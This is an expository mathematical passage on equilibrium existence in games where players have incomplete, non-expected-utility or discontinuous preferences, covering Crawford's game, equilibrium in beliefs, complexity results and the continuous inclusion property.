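The more pairs of outcomes a player cannot compare, the fewer better replies they have, and the more equilibria the game has. If no player can compare any outcomes, every profile is an equilibrium. Rigby estimated how fast the set of equilibria grows in Shapley's games. If the payoff vectors have K + 1 components, each player's weights have K independent ratios, so the equilibria of a two-player game typically form a set with 2K parameters.

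Rigby did not consider this a defect. A vector payoff means that the modeler could not answer some of the questions needed for a numerical game, so the theory should not be expected to give a single answer. The set of equilibria may still be a small part of the mixed profiles, as with the segment in the square. It also shows which exchange rates between the criteria are worth estimating more precisely.

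Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen (2015) use partial information about the weights in this way in *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences*. If we know only that player 1 gives the first criterion a weight between 1/2 and 3/4, q must lie between 5/12 and 1/2, a quarter of the original range. When the player is an organisation, such information could come from its internal politics. *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations* relates Shapley's equilibria to a model in which factions inside each player bargain with one another.

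The usual refinements of Nash equilibrium may not help much. According to a review of *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, Bade wanted clear results on refinements such as perfection, which tests whether an equilibrium survives small mistakes, but hinted that this direction was less promising than one might hope. Evren proposes a refinement for pure strategies, which keeps an equilibrium only if no player prefers a mixed strategy to their own. It would exclude (4, 4) in the example with three pure strategies. For the "all rise" preferences that Evren studies, the remaining equilibria are exactly those that one can find with some choice of utility functions. But the refinement does not narrow the set of mixed equilibria.

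Kokkala and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a player who cannot compare an equilibrium strategy with some alternative has no clear reason to keep to the equilibrium. They also doubt that a player who cannot rank all outcomes would have preferences over lotteries. They therefore replace equilibrium with rationalisable strategies, which they define without probabilities. Each player considers a set of the others' strategies possible, and rejects any strategy if another gives a better outcome against everything in that set. In a finite game, we find the rationalisable strategies by repeatedly removing those that players would reject. At least one always remains for each player, because preferences are transitive and each player has finitely many strategies. Further information about preferences can remove rationalisable strategies but never add any.

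This answers the objection about incentives but does not make the predictions sharper. In the two-criteria game, T is better than B on both criteria against L and worse on both against R, so player 1 has a reason to play each. Player 2 also has a reason to play each strategy. Every pure strategy is therefore rationalisable, whereas equilibrium at least fixes p at 1/2.

Status-quo rules predict more by adding an assumption about what people do when they cannot compare their options. Evren describes two-stage procedures in which a person first rules out every option that they like less than some other option, then uses a further criterion to choose from the rest. Several models of reference-dependent choice have this structure.

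Suppose that player 1's status quo is B, and that she leaves it only for a strategy that is better on both criteria. She then plays T when q is above 2/3 and B otherwise. The game then has no equilibrium, since player 2 responds to B with L and to T with R. If player 1 is also willing to mix at q = 2/3, where T is worth (1, 0) and B is worth (0, 0), the only equilibrium is (1/2, 2/3). With T as the status quo, the same reasoning gives (1/2, 1/3). A status-quo rule can therefore reduce the segment of equilibria to one point, but it can also eliminate every equilibrium by making a player's choice jump. If the status quo is whatever the players are already doing, the rule excludes none of the equilibria, and which one occurs depends on where the players started.

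### Order in place of convexity

Some existence theorems for incomplete preferences rely on strategic complementarity instead of weights or convexity. They assume that strategies are ordered, such as from low to high prices, and that each player wants to move up when the others do.

Consider a finite game in pure strategies where each player has a lowest strategy. Let F(x) be the set of profiles made up of one undominated reply to x for each player. Suppose that F(x) is never empty and that F is increasing, in the sense that if x ≤ x′, then for every y in F(x) there is a y′ in F(x′) with y ≤ y′. Then the game has an equilibrium. To find one, start from the lowest profile x_0 and choose any x_1 in F(x_0). Since x_0 ≤ x_1, there is an x_2 in F(x_1) with x_1 ≤ x_2, and so on. The sequence never goes down and there are finitely many profiles, so x_{n+1} = x_n for some n. Since x_{n+1} lies in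 F(x_n), x_n is an equilibrium.

With infinitely many strategies, the sequence may rise forever. The theorems then assume that the set of profiles is chain-complete, meaning that every chain (a set in which any two elements are comparable) has a least upper bound. Alexander Abian and Arthur Brown proved that an increasing function f on a chain-complete set has a fixed point if a ≤ f(a) for some a in the set. *Order-theoretical fixed point theorems for correspondences and application in game theory* (Yu, 2024) generalises this theorem to correspondences.

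One proof uses Zorn's lemma, by which a non-empty ordered set has a maximal element if each of its chains has an upper bound in the set. Let A be the set of points x with x ≤ f(x). It contains a. If s is the least upper bound of a chain in A, then x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(s) for every x in the chain, so s ≤ f(s) and s is in A. By Zorn's lemma, A has a maximal element m. Since m ≤ f(m) and f is increasing, f(m) ≤ f(f(m)), so f(m) is in A. Because m is maximal, f(m) = m.

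The function f need not be continuous. On [0, 1], for example, an increasing function may jump up but never down, so its graph cannot jump from above the diagonal to below it. The starting point a is necessary, as Yu shows with two incomparable points and a function that swaps them.

Li (2014), in *Fixed point theorems on partially ordered topological vector spaces and their applications*, uses Zorn's lemma to prove a fixed point theorem for correspondences and applies it to games with partially ordered payoffs. Li assumes that the correspondence F is increasing in the sense above, that some y lies below an element of F(y), and that each F(x) contains upper bounds for certain chains. The main example is a prisoner's dilemma with two crimes, one punished by prison and the other by a fine, in which the suspects will not trade off years in prison against money.

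Guaranteeing that replies are increasing requires stronger conditions when preferences are incomplete. *Complementarity with incomplete preferences* shows that the standard complementarity conditions for complete preferences do not guarantee a pure-strategy equilibrium when preferences are incomplete but acyclic. It adds a closure condition that replaces the convexity assumption in Shafer and Sonnenschein's theorem. Kukushkin (2010), in *Strategic complementarity and substitutability without transitive indifference*, proves existence for some games in which each player's strategies form a chain but indifference is not transitive.

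These theorems do not apply to matching pennies, where Row wants to match Column but Column wants to do the opposite of Row. In the two-criteria game, player 1 likewise wants a higher p when q is high, while player 2 wants a lower q when p is high. Reversing the order of one player's strategies does not make the theorems apply, because it reverses both relationships.

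## What is lost when convexity or continuity fails

The general existence theorem drops completeness and transitivity but still requires that x_i never lie in co P_i(x) and that P_i be lower semicontinuous. A complete and transitive ranking guarantees neither condition. Without them, a finite game may have no equilibrium even if every player can rank all the lotteries.

### A dislike of mixing

Suppose that Row, in matching pennies, finds randomising a nuisance. Row's value for showing heads with probability p is the chance of winning minus a small cost, which is zero for a pure strategy and highest for a fair coin:

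(1 − q) + p(2q − 1) − p(1 − p)/10.

When q = 1/2, heads and tails are each worth 0.5 to Row, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them is worth only 0.475. For every q, Row's value is strictly convex in p (its graph curves upwards), so the maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. Row shows heads if q is above 1/2 and tails if q is below 1/2. At q = 1/2 Row is willing to do either but not to mix them. Column maximises expected utility and mixes only when p = 1/2, which Row never chooses. Only the four pure profiles remain, and in each of them one of the players would rather switch, so the game has no equilibrium.

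Row has a continuous utility function, so P_1 has an open graph, but convexity fails. At p = q = 1/2, Row prefers every other probability to 1/2, and the convex hull of those probabilities contains 1/2.

In this example Row cares about the act of randomising as well as its results. If Row cared only about the lottery over outcomes, p = q = 1/2 would still be an equilibrium, because when q = 1/2 Row wins half the time whatever p is, and so would have no reason to prefer one p to another.

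### Crawford's game

Crawford (1990) removed this exception in *Equilibrium without Independence* by making the prizes unequal. Column pays Row the amounts in the table, where a and b are positive and different.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | a | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | b |

Both players prefer a lottery that shifts probability towards more money. At least one has strictly quasiconvex preferences, which means that a mixture of two different lotteries is always worse than the better of the two. The best reply to a pure strategy is then pure, and no pure profile is an equilibrium, so both players would have to mix in any equilibrium. But a player with strictly quasiconvex preferences never mixes when the strategies lead to different lotteries, as they always do when a and b differ, so there is no equilibrium.

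The case a = b is rare. Crawford cites a result of von Neumann and Morgenstern on two-player zero-sum games. For such a game to have an equilibrium at which neither player can change the distribution of money, each payoff must appear equally often in every row, and equally often in every column.

For example, let a = 1 and b = 2. Suppose that Row values a lottery at its mean minus its variance, a common rule in finance, and that Column maximises expected money. *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers* (Fiat and Papadimitriou, 2010) uses players of this kind. If Column plays Left with probability q, Top is worth q² to Row and Bottom (1 − q)(2 − 4q). These values are equal at q = 1 − 1/√3, or about 0.423.

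| Row's strategy at q ≈ 0.423 | Mean | Variance | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0.423 | 0.244 | 0.179 |
| Bottom | 1.155 | 0.976 | 0.179 |
| Fair coin between them | 0.789 | 0.744 | 0.045 |

The coin is worth less because it adds variation from the difference between the two means. Row therefore jumps from Bottom to Top as q passes 0.423, while Column mixes only when Row plays Top with probability 2/3.

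The experiments that Crawford reviews don't settle whether people like or dislike mixtures. In one by Coombs and Huang, subjects ranked two lotteries and a random mixture of them. Expected utility could not account for 45% of the rankings. Of these, 59% were consistent with liking mixtures and 41% with disliking them. Later experiments found a roughly even split. There is also a theoretical reason to expect people to dislike mixtures, since someone who has to make other plans before the uncertainty is resolved would like to know which lottery they face, even if they maximise expected utility over the final results.

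### Reading mixtures as beliefs

Crawford's remedy reinterprets the probabilities as beliefs, so neither player has to randomize. The number p becomes Column's belief about Row, and q becomes Row's belief about Column. An *equilibrium in beliefs* is a pair of beliefs in which each player expects the other to choose only best replies, given the other's own belief.

With two players and continuous utility functions, an equilibrium in beliefs exists by Kakutani's theorem, applied to the convex hulls of the best-reply sets. The fixed points are exactly the equilibria in beliefs. Crawford instead makes the preferences convex and applies Debreu's theorem. In the numerical example, Column believes that Row plays Top with probability 2/3, and Row believes that Column plays Left with probability 0.423. Both rows are then best replies for Row, who picks one and gets a lottery worth 0.179.

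Crawford argues that rationality does not require players to be as uncertain about their own choices as their opponents are. This also answers the objection that people in business do not randomise. But the equilibrium no longer describes what anyone does. If Row always picks Top, Column's belief is wrong, and nothing in the model corrects it. Row would also refuse to play the mixture that Column expects, whereas a player with expected utility preferences would be willing to. The definition also requires both players' beliefs to be common knowledge.

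If utilities are quasiconcave, so that the strategies at least as good as any given one form a convex set, best-reply sets are convex and every equilibrium in beliefs is a Nash equilibrium. This equivalence depends on preferences being ordered. For the player whose undominated strategies form a bent path from A to C to B, the equal mixture of A and B would be an acceptable belief, even though the player prefers C to that mixture. If a cycle leaves a player with no undominated strategy, the opponent has no acceptable belief about what that player will do.

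Later work changed the assumptions about what players know or believe. Interactive epistemology, the study of what players know about one another, had already given conditions under which the beliefs of expected-utility players form a Nash equilibrium. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* extends those conditions to a large class of other preferences. In *Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty*, Lo (1995) uses a closed convex set of probability measures to represent the beliefs of players who are not confident enough to settle on a single measure.

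### Whose draw comes first

Crawford's players multiply the probabilities of two draws, their own and the opponent's, and care only about the final chance of each outcome. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, drop this assumption. Their players evaluate the later draw first, replace it with the sure amount they consider equally good, and then evaluate the earlier draw. The result can depend on which draw a player thinks of as coming first.

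In an example from Dekel and colleagues, a player values a lottery at the average of its worse half. For instance, a lottery that pays 0 with probability 1/3 and 3 otherwise is worth 1, because its worse half consists of a 1/3 chance of 0 and a 1/6 chance of 3. The payoffs below, with player 1's listed first, lead to the best replies that Dekel and colleagues report. Player 2 maximises expected payoff.

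| | L | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | 0; 1 | 3; 0 |
| B | 2; 0 | 1; 1 |

Player 2 mixes only if player 1 plays T with probability 1/2, so an equilibrium requires player 1 to be willing to play T and B with equal probability. T and B are equally good for her only when player 2 plays L with probability 1/3, and each is then worth 1. How she values the equal mixture depends on how she thinks about the random draws.

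| How player 1 treats the two draws | Value of the coin | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplies the probabilities | 2/3 | None |
| Own draw comes first | 1 | T with probability 1/2, L with probability 1/3 |
| Opponent's draw comes first | 1/3 | None |

If her own draw comes first, it leads to either T or B. She values each at 1, so she also values the coin toss between them at 1. If the opponent's draw comes first, she faces a coin toss between 0 and 2 after L, which she values at 0, and a coin toss between 3 and 1 after R, which she values at 1. She values a 1/3 chance of 0 and a 2/3 chance of 1 at 1/3.

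The argument for players who put their own draw first is general. All best pure strategies are equivalent to the same sure amount, so every mixture of them is a best reply, and Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium. For a player who puts the opponent's draw first, Dekel and colleagues prove that best-reply sets are convex in every game only if the player maximises expected utility. They leave open whether guaranteeing an equilibrium in every game also requires expected utility.

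A player who treats her own draw as happening before the other players' draws is willing to carry out its result, because every strategy she might draw is a best reply. A player who strictly prefers a mixture to its components may want to draw again once she sees the result. Mark Machina answers that a risk she has already borne still affects her preferences, so a plan that was best beforehand remains best. Dekel and colleagues show that this conflicts with backwards induction, which treats the rest of a game as a new game. *Dynamic consistency in games without expected utility* looks for conditions on preferences that make plans consistent in games with several moves.

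### How hard it is to tell

By Nash's theorem, every finite game has an equilibrium when players maximise expected utility, although finding one may be hard. For players with other preferences, even deciding whether an equilibrium exists can be hard.

Fiat and Papadimitriou show that every game has an equilibrium if each player's value is concave in their own probabilities. From any profile, let each player move to the strategy with the highest value after subtracting the squared distance moved. This reply is unique and continuous, so Brouwer's theorem applies. Finding an equilibrium is in PPAD if these replies can be computed efficiently. Somewhat surprisingly, a player who values the mean *plus* the variance meets the concavity condition, because mixing adds variance.

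Risk-averse players are usually in the opposite position. Fiat and Papadimitriou prove that a player whose value is strictly convex in their own probabilities plays a pure strategy in any equilibrium, as long as different pure strategies always give different distributions of payoffs. A game with randomly drawn payoffs meets this condition with probability one, so such players almost never have a mixed equilibrium. About 63% of large random games have a pure equilibrium, and the remaining 37% or so have none. In two-by-two games, the share without an equilibrium is one in eight, since only 2 of the 16 possible patterns of best replies form a cycle.

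*The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* (Mavronicolas and Monien, 2015) points out that mean minus variance does not quite meet the theorem's definition of strict convexity, because mixing two lotteries with equal means adds no extra variance. It also explains that mixed equilibria are rare for these players because all the pure strategies a player mixes must have the same mean as well as the same value. In the example with prizes of 1 and 2, Top and Bottom have equal means at q = 2/3 but equal values at q = 0.423, so no q satisfies both conditions.

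Fiat and Papadimitriou also argued that deciding whether a two-player game with such players has an equilibrium is NP-complete. Their construction starts from a logical formula. Players choose statements that could be true or false, and a consistent set of choices is stable only if it satisfies every clause of the formula. If no set of choices does, the players fall back on a copy of Crawford's game, which has no equilibrium. The game would then have an equilibrium exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

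Mavronicolas and Monien found flaws in the proof, and Fiat and Papadimitriou agreed that it "has gaps and errors", though they believed that these could be fixed. Mavronicolas and Monien supplied new proofs of hardness for players who add a multiple of the variance, or of the standard deviation, to an expected cost. For two players, the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning it remains hard even when all the numbers in the game are small. It is also strongly NP-hard in games with many players who have only two strategies each, when they add the variance or the standard deviation itself. The two-player proof again uses Crawford's game as the part with no equilibrium.

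*Conditional value-at-risk* (2017) extends both non-existence and hardness to players who judge a lottery by the average of its worst outcomes, like the player who averaged the worse half. *NP-hardness of equilibria in case of risk-averse players* covers a broader class of two-player games. According to Mavronicolas and Monien, a correlated equilibrium always exists for players who add the variance to an expected cost. But Fiat and Papadimitriou note that Crawford's game has none if the players value a lottery at the average of its best and worst possible payoffs.

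### The continuous inclusion property

Continuity is easier to weaken than convexity. A fixed-point proof does not need the whole of P to behave well, only enough of it near each point. Wei He and Nicholas Yannelis expressed this idea in a condition that they introduced in 2016 and 2017:

*A correspondence P has the continuous inclusion property at x if there are an open set O containing x and a correspondence F on O such that F(z) is a non-empty subset of P(z) for every z in O, and co F has a closed graph.*

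Bhowmik and Yannelis give an example on the real line. Let P(0) = [0, 1] and P(x) = {0} for every other x. P is not lower semicontinuous at 0, because 1 belongs to P(0) and nothing near 1 belongs to P(x) for any other x. But P still contains the constant correspondence {0}.

Kakutani's theorem already covers that example on a compact interval. The following correspondence on [0, 1] is outside the reach of the earlier theorems.

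| x | P(x) | F(x) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1/2 | (0.6, 1] | {1} |
| 1/2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Above 1/2 | [0, 0.4) | {0} |

The graph of P is not closed, because the intervals lack an endpoint. P is also not lower semicontinuous at 1/2, and it has no continuous selection, because a selection would have to jump from above 0.6 to below 0.4. But F has convex values and a closed graph, so P has the continuous inclusion property everywhere. P also has a fixed point at 1/2.

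This holds in general:

*Let X be a non-empty, compact, convex subset of Euclidean space, and let P be a correspondence from X to X with non-empty convex values. If P has the continuous inclusion property at every x, it has a fixed point.*

The proof combines the averaging construction for continuous selections with Kakutani's theorem.

1. *Keep finitely many pieces.* The sets O cover X, and X is compact, so finitely many of them, O_1, …, O_k, are enough. Let F_1, …, F_k be the corresponding correspondences.
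2. *Choose weights.* As before, use distances to define continuous functions g_1, …, g_k that add up to 1, with g_i(x) positive exactly when x is in O_i.
3. *Average the sets.* Let H(x) contain every sum g_1(x)z_1 + … + g_k(x)z_k in which z_i belongs to co F_i(x) whenever g_i(x) is positive. The other terms are zero. H(x) is non-empty and convex, and it lies inside P(x) because P(x) is convex.
4. *Check the graph.* Suppose x_n converges to x, and y_n in H(x_n) converges to y. If g_i(x) is positive, the points z_i used for y_n have a subsequence that converges to a point of co F_i(x), because co F_i has a closed graph. If g_i(x) is zero, the ith term shrinks to zero. So y lies in H(x).
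5. *Apply Kakutani's theorem* to H. Its fixed point is also a fixed point of P.

The earlier fixed-point theorems correspond to different choices of F:

- For Kakutani's theorem, P itself has a closed graph, so take F = P on all of X.
- For Browder's theorem, pick any y in P(x) and let F(z) = {y} on the lower section of y, which is open.
- For lower semicontinuous correspondences in Euclidean space, Michael's theorem gives a continuous selection f, so take F(z) = {f(z)}.

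This theorem therefore includes all three.

To use the property in the Gale and Mas-Colell proof for a game, suppose that P_i has it wherever P_i(x) is non-empty. The set U_i of such points is then open, because each F is non-empty throughout its O. The averaging construction also works on U_i, with finitely many pieces near each point, and gives a correspondence inside co P_i with a closed graph. We replace the single-valued selection with this correspondence and keep the rest of the proof unchanged. If x_i never lies in co P_i(x), the game has a Nash equilibrium.

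A majorant contains P, whereas F is contained in P. The person in the earlier example, whose only preference was for 1 over 1/2, has a majorant at 1/2 but no F, because P is empty at every other nearby point.

### Discontinuous payoffs

Economists wanted these results mainly for games such as price competition, shop location, and auctions, where a small change in strategy can win or lose a whole market.

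Suppose two firms with no costs each set a price from 0 to 1. A single buyer takes the lower price and tosses a coin if the prices are equal. At (0.6, 0.6) each firm earns 0.3 on average, so firm 1's better replies are the prices above 0.3 and below 0.6. If firm 1 instead charges 0.59, it already earns 0.59, and its only better replies lie between 0.59 and 0.6. The price 0.4 is no longer a better reply, and neither is any price close to it, so P_1 is not lower semicontinuous. The continuous inclusion property also fails, because as firm 1's price approaches 0.6 from below, its better replies converge to 0.6, which is not a better reply at the tie.

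The game nevertheless has an equilibrium, with both prices at 0. At every profile close to (0.6, 0.6), at least one firm could gain a lot by undercutting, but which firm it is depends on the profile. Philip Reny's 1999 condition, *better-reply security*, allows for this. It requires that, for every profile x that is not an equilibrium and every payoff vector that is a limit of payoffs along profiles converging to x, some player has a strategy that guarantees strictly more than their payoff in that vector, even if the others move slightly away from x. Near the tie, the possible limits are (0.6, 0), (0, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.3). In each case, a firm receiving 0.3 or less can guarantee itself 0.55 by charging 0.55.

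Reny proved in 1999 that a game has a pure-strategy equilibrium if it meets this condition, strategy sets are compact and convex, and each player's payoff is bounded and quasiconcave in their own strategy. That theorem assumes payoff functions, but in 2016 Reny published a version that does not require complete or transitive preferences. Carmona and Podczeck (2015), in *Existence of Nash equilibrium in ordinal games with discontinuous preferences*, allow preferences to be arbitrary binary relations. Their main theorem generalises both a result of Reny's for ordered preferences and a result of He and Yannelis's for abstract economies with non-ordered preferences.

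### Discontinuity in finite games

Little of this matters for finite games with expected utility. If the two firms could choose only from a finite list of prices, each firm's expected profit would be a polynomial in the probabilities of choosing each price, and therefore continuous. Nash's theorem would apply even if profits jumped sharply from one price to the next. In a finite game, discontinuity can come only from how players compare lotteries.

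It can arise even with a complete and transitive ranking. Suppose a smuggler chooses between a cheap route and a dear one, and a patrol watches one of them. The smuggler first compares the chances of capture and considers money only if these are equal. Let p be the probability of the cheap route and q the probability that the patrol watches the dear one. The chance of capture is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q + p(1 − 2q).

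The smuggler wants a higher p when q is above 1/2 and a lower p when it is below. At q = 1/2 both routes are equally safe, so the smuggler wants a higher p to save money. So the smuggler is content only at p = 1 or p = 0. The patrol wants to maximise the chance of capture, so it mixes only at p = 1/2. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

This smuggler satisfies the independence axiom and has convex sets of better replies, so only continuity fails. At q = 1/2 the smuggler prefers the cheap route, but any fall in q reverses this preference. If the smuggler instead maximised the money saved minus M times the chance of capture, where the cheap route saves 1, the game would have an equilibrium at p = 1/2 and q = 1/2 − 1/(2M). As M grows, this equilibrium approaches p = q = 1/2, which is not an equilibrium for the original smuggler.

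The continuous inclusion property separates such harmful jumps from harmless ones. Suppose a player always wants a higher p. When q = 0 she accepts any increase, but when q is positive she accepts moving at most halfway from p to 1. P_1 is not lower semicontinuous at q = 0, because a move all the way to 1 is acceptable there but not at any positive q. But moving exactly halfway is acceptable at every q, which gives a continuous F. One has to check the property for P_i, not for the preference over lotteries. In the earlier game where lower semicontinuity was lost in passing from lotteries to strategies, player 1's preference over lotteries has the property and there is still no equilibrium.

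### Infinite dimensions

If strategy sets have infinitely many dimensions, even a ranked, convex and lower semicontinuous preference on a compact set can lack a maximal element. Let K be the set of sequences y_1, y_2, … with 0 ≤ y_n ≤ 1/n, where the distance between two sequences is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. K is compact and convex. The score of a sequence with finitely many non-zero terms is the position of its last non-zero term, or 0 if every term is zero. All other sequences score −1. A preference for higher scores has no maximal element, because for every sequence there is another with a higher score.

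P(x) is convex, since an average of sequences has a non-zero term wherever one of them does. P is also lower semicontinuous, because every P(x) meets every non-empty open subset of K. We can cut off any sequence in K far along and add a tiny term further still, which gives a nearby sequence with as high a score as we like. In Euclidean space, P(x) could not come arbitrarily close to every point of K in this way, because a convex set that did so would contain the interior of K.

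Michael's 1956 counterexample concerns selections on [0, 1]. Here is a version with values in K. List the rational numbers in [0, 1] as r_1, r_2, …. If x is irrational, let P(x) be the set of all sequences in K with finitely many non-zero terms. If x = r_n, let P(x) contain only those whose nth term is 1/n. P is lower semicontinuous because setting the nth term of a sequence to 1/n moves it a distance of at most 1/n, and all the other rationals very close to a given point come late in the list. If f were a continuous selection, its nth term would be positive at r_n, and so in some neighbourhood of r_n. By Baire's theorem, some x lies in infinitely many of these neighbourhoods. Then f(x) would have infinitely many non-zero terms, which is impossible because every member of P(x) has only finitely many.

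Requiring open lower sections rules out both examples. The person who prefers high scores prefers (1, 0, 0, …) to the zero sequence, but not to sequences arbitrarily close to zero whose only non-zero term comes later. The averaging construction, which relies on open lower sections, works in any dimension. The continuous inclusion property also works in infinite-dimensional spaces under suitable conditions, because Fan and Irving Glicksberg extended Kakutani's theorem to them.

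In a game with a continuum of players, a strategy profile is a function on the set of players, so the space of profiles has infinitely many dimensions even if each player chooses a single number. Yannelis (1987), in *Equilibria in Non Cooperative Models of Competition*, proved an existence theorem for such games with non-ordered preferences. Bhowmik and Yannelis (2024), in *Equilibria in Abstract Economies with a Continuum of Agents*, also allow preferences to be discontinuous. In their model, two profiles are close when finitely many averages of the players' strategies are close, and the equilibrium condition holds for almost all players.

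Bhowmik and Yannelis's proof needs a selection that is continuous in the profile and measurable in the player, so that one can average the players' choices. A closed graph does not guarantee a continuous selection, as Row's best replies in matching pennies show. They therefore require F to be lower semicontinuous, and add conditions that make the different choices of F fit together measurably across players.

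The same kind of selection helps when preferences depend on a random state, such as the weather. Each state may have an equilibrium, but picking one separately for each state could give a function too irregular to have an expected value. In 2025, Bhowmik and Yannelis proved that, under similar conditions, one can choose the equilibrium as a measurable function of the state. They also derived results on Bayesian equilibrium, in which players have private information about the state.
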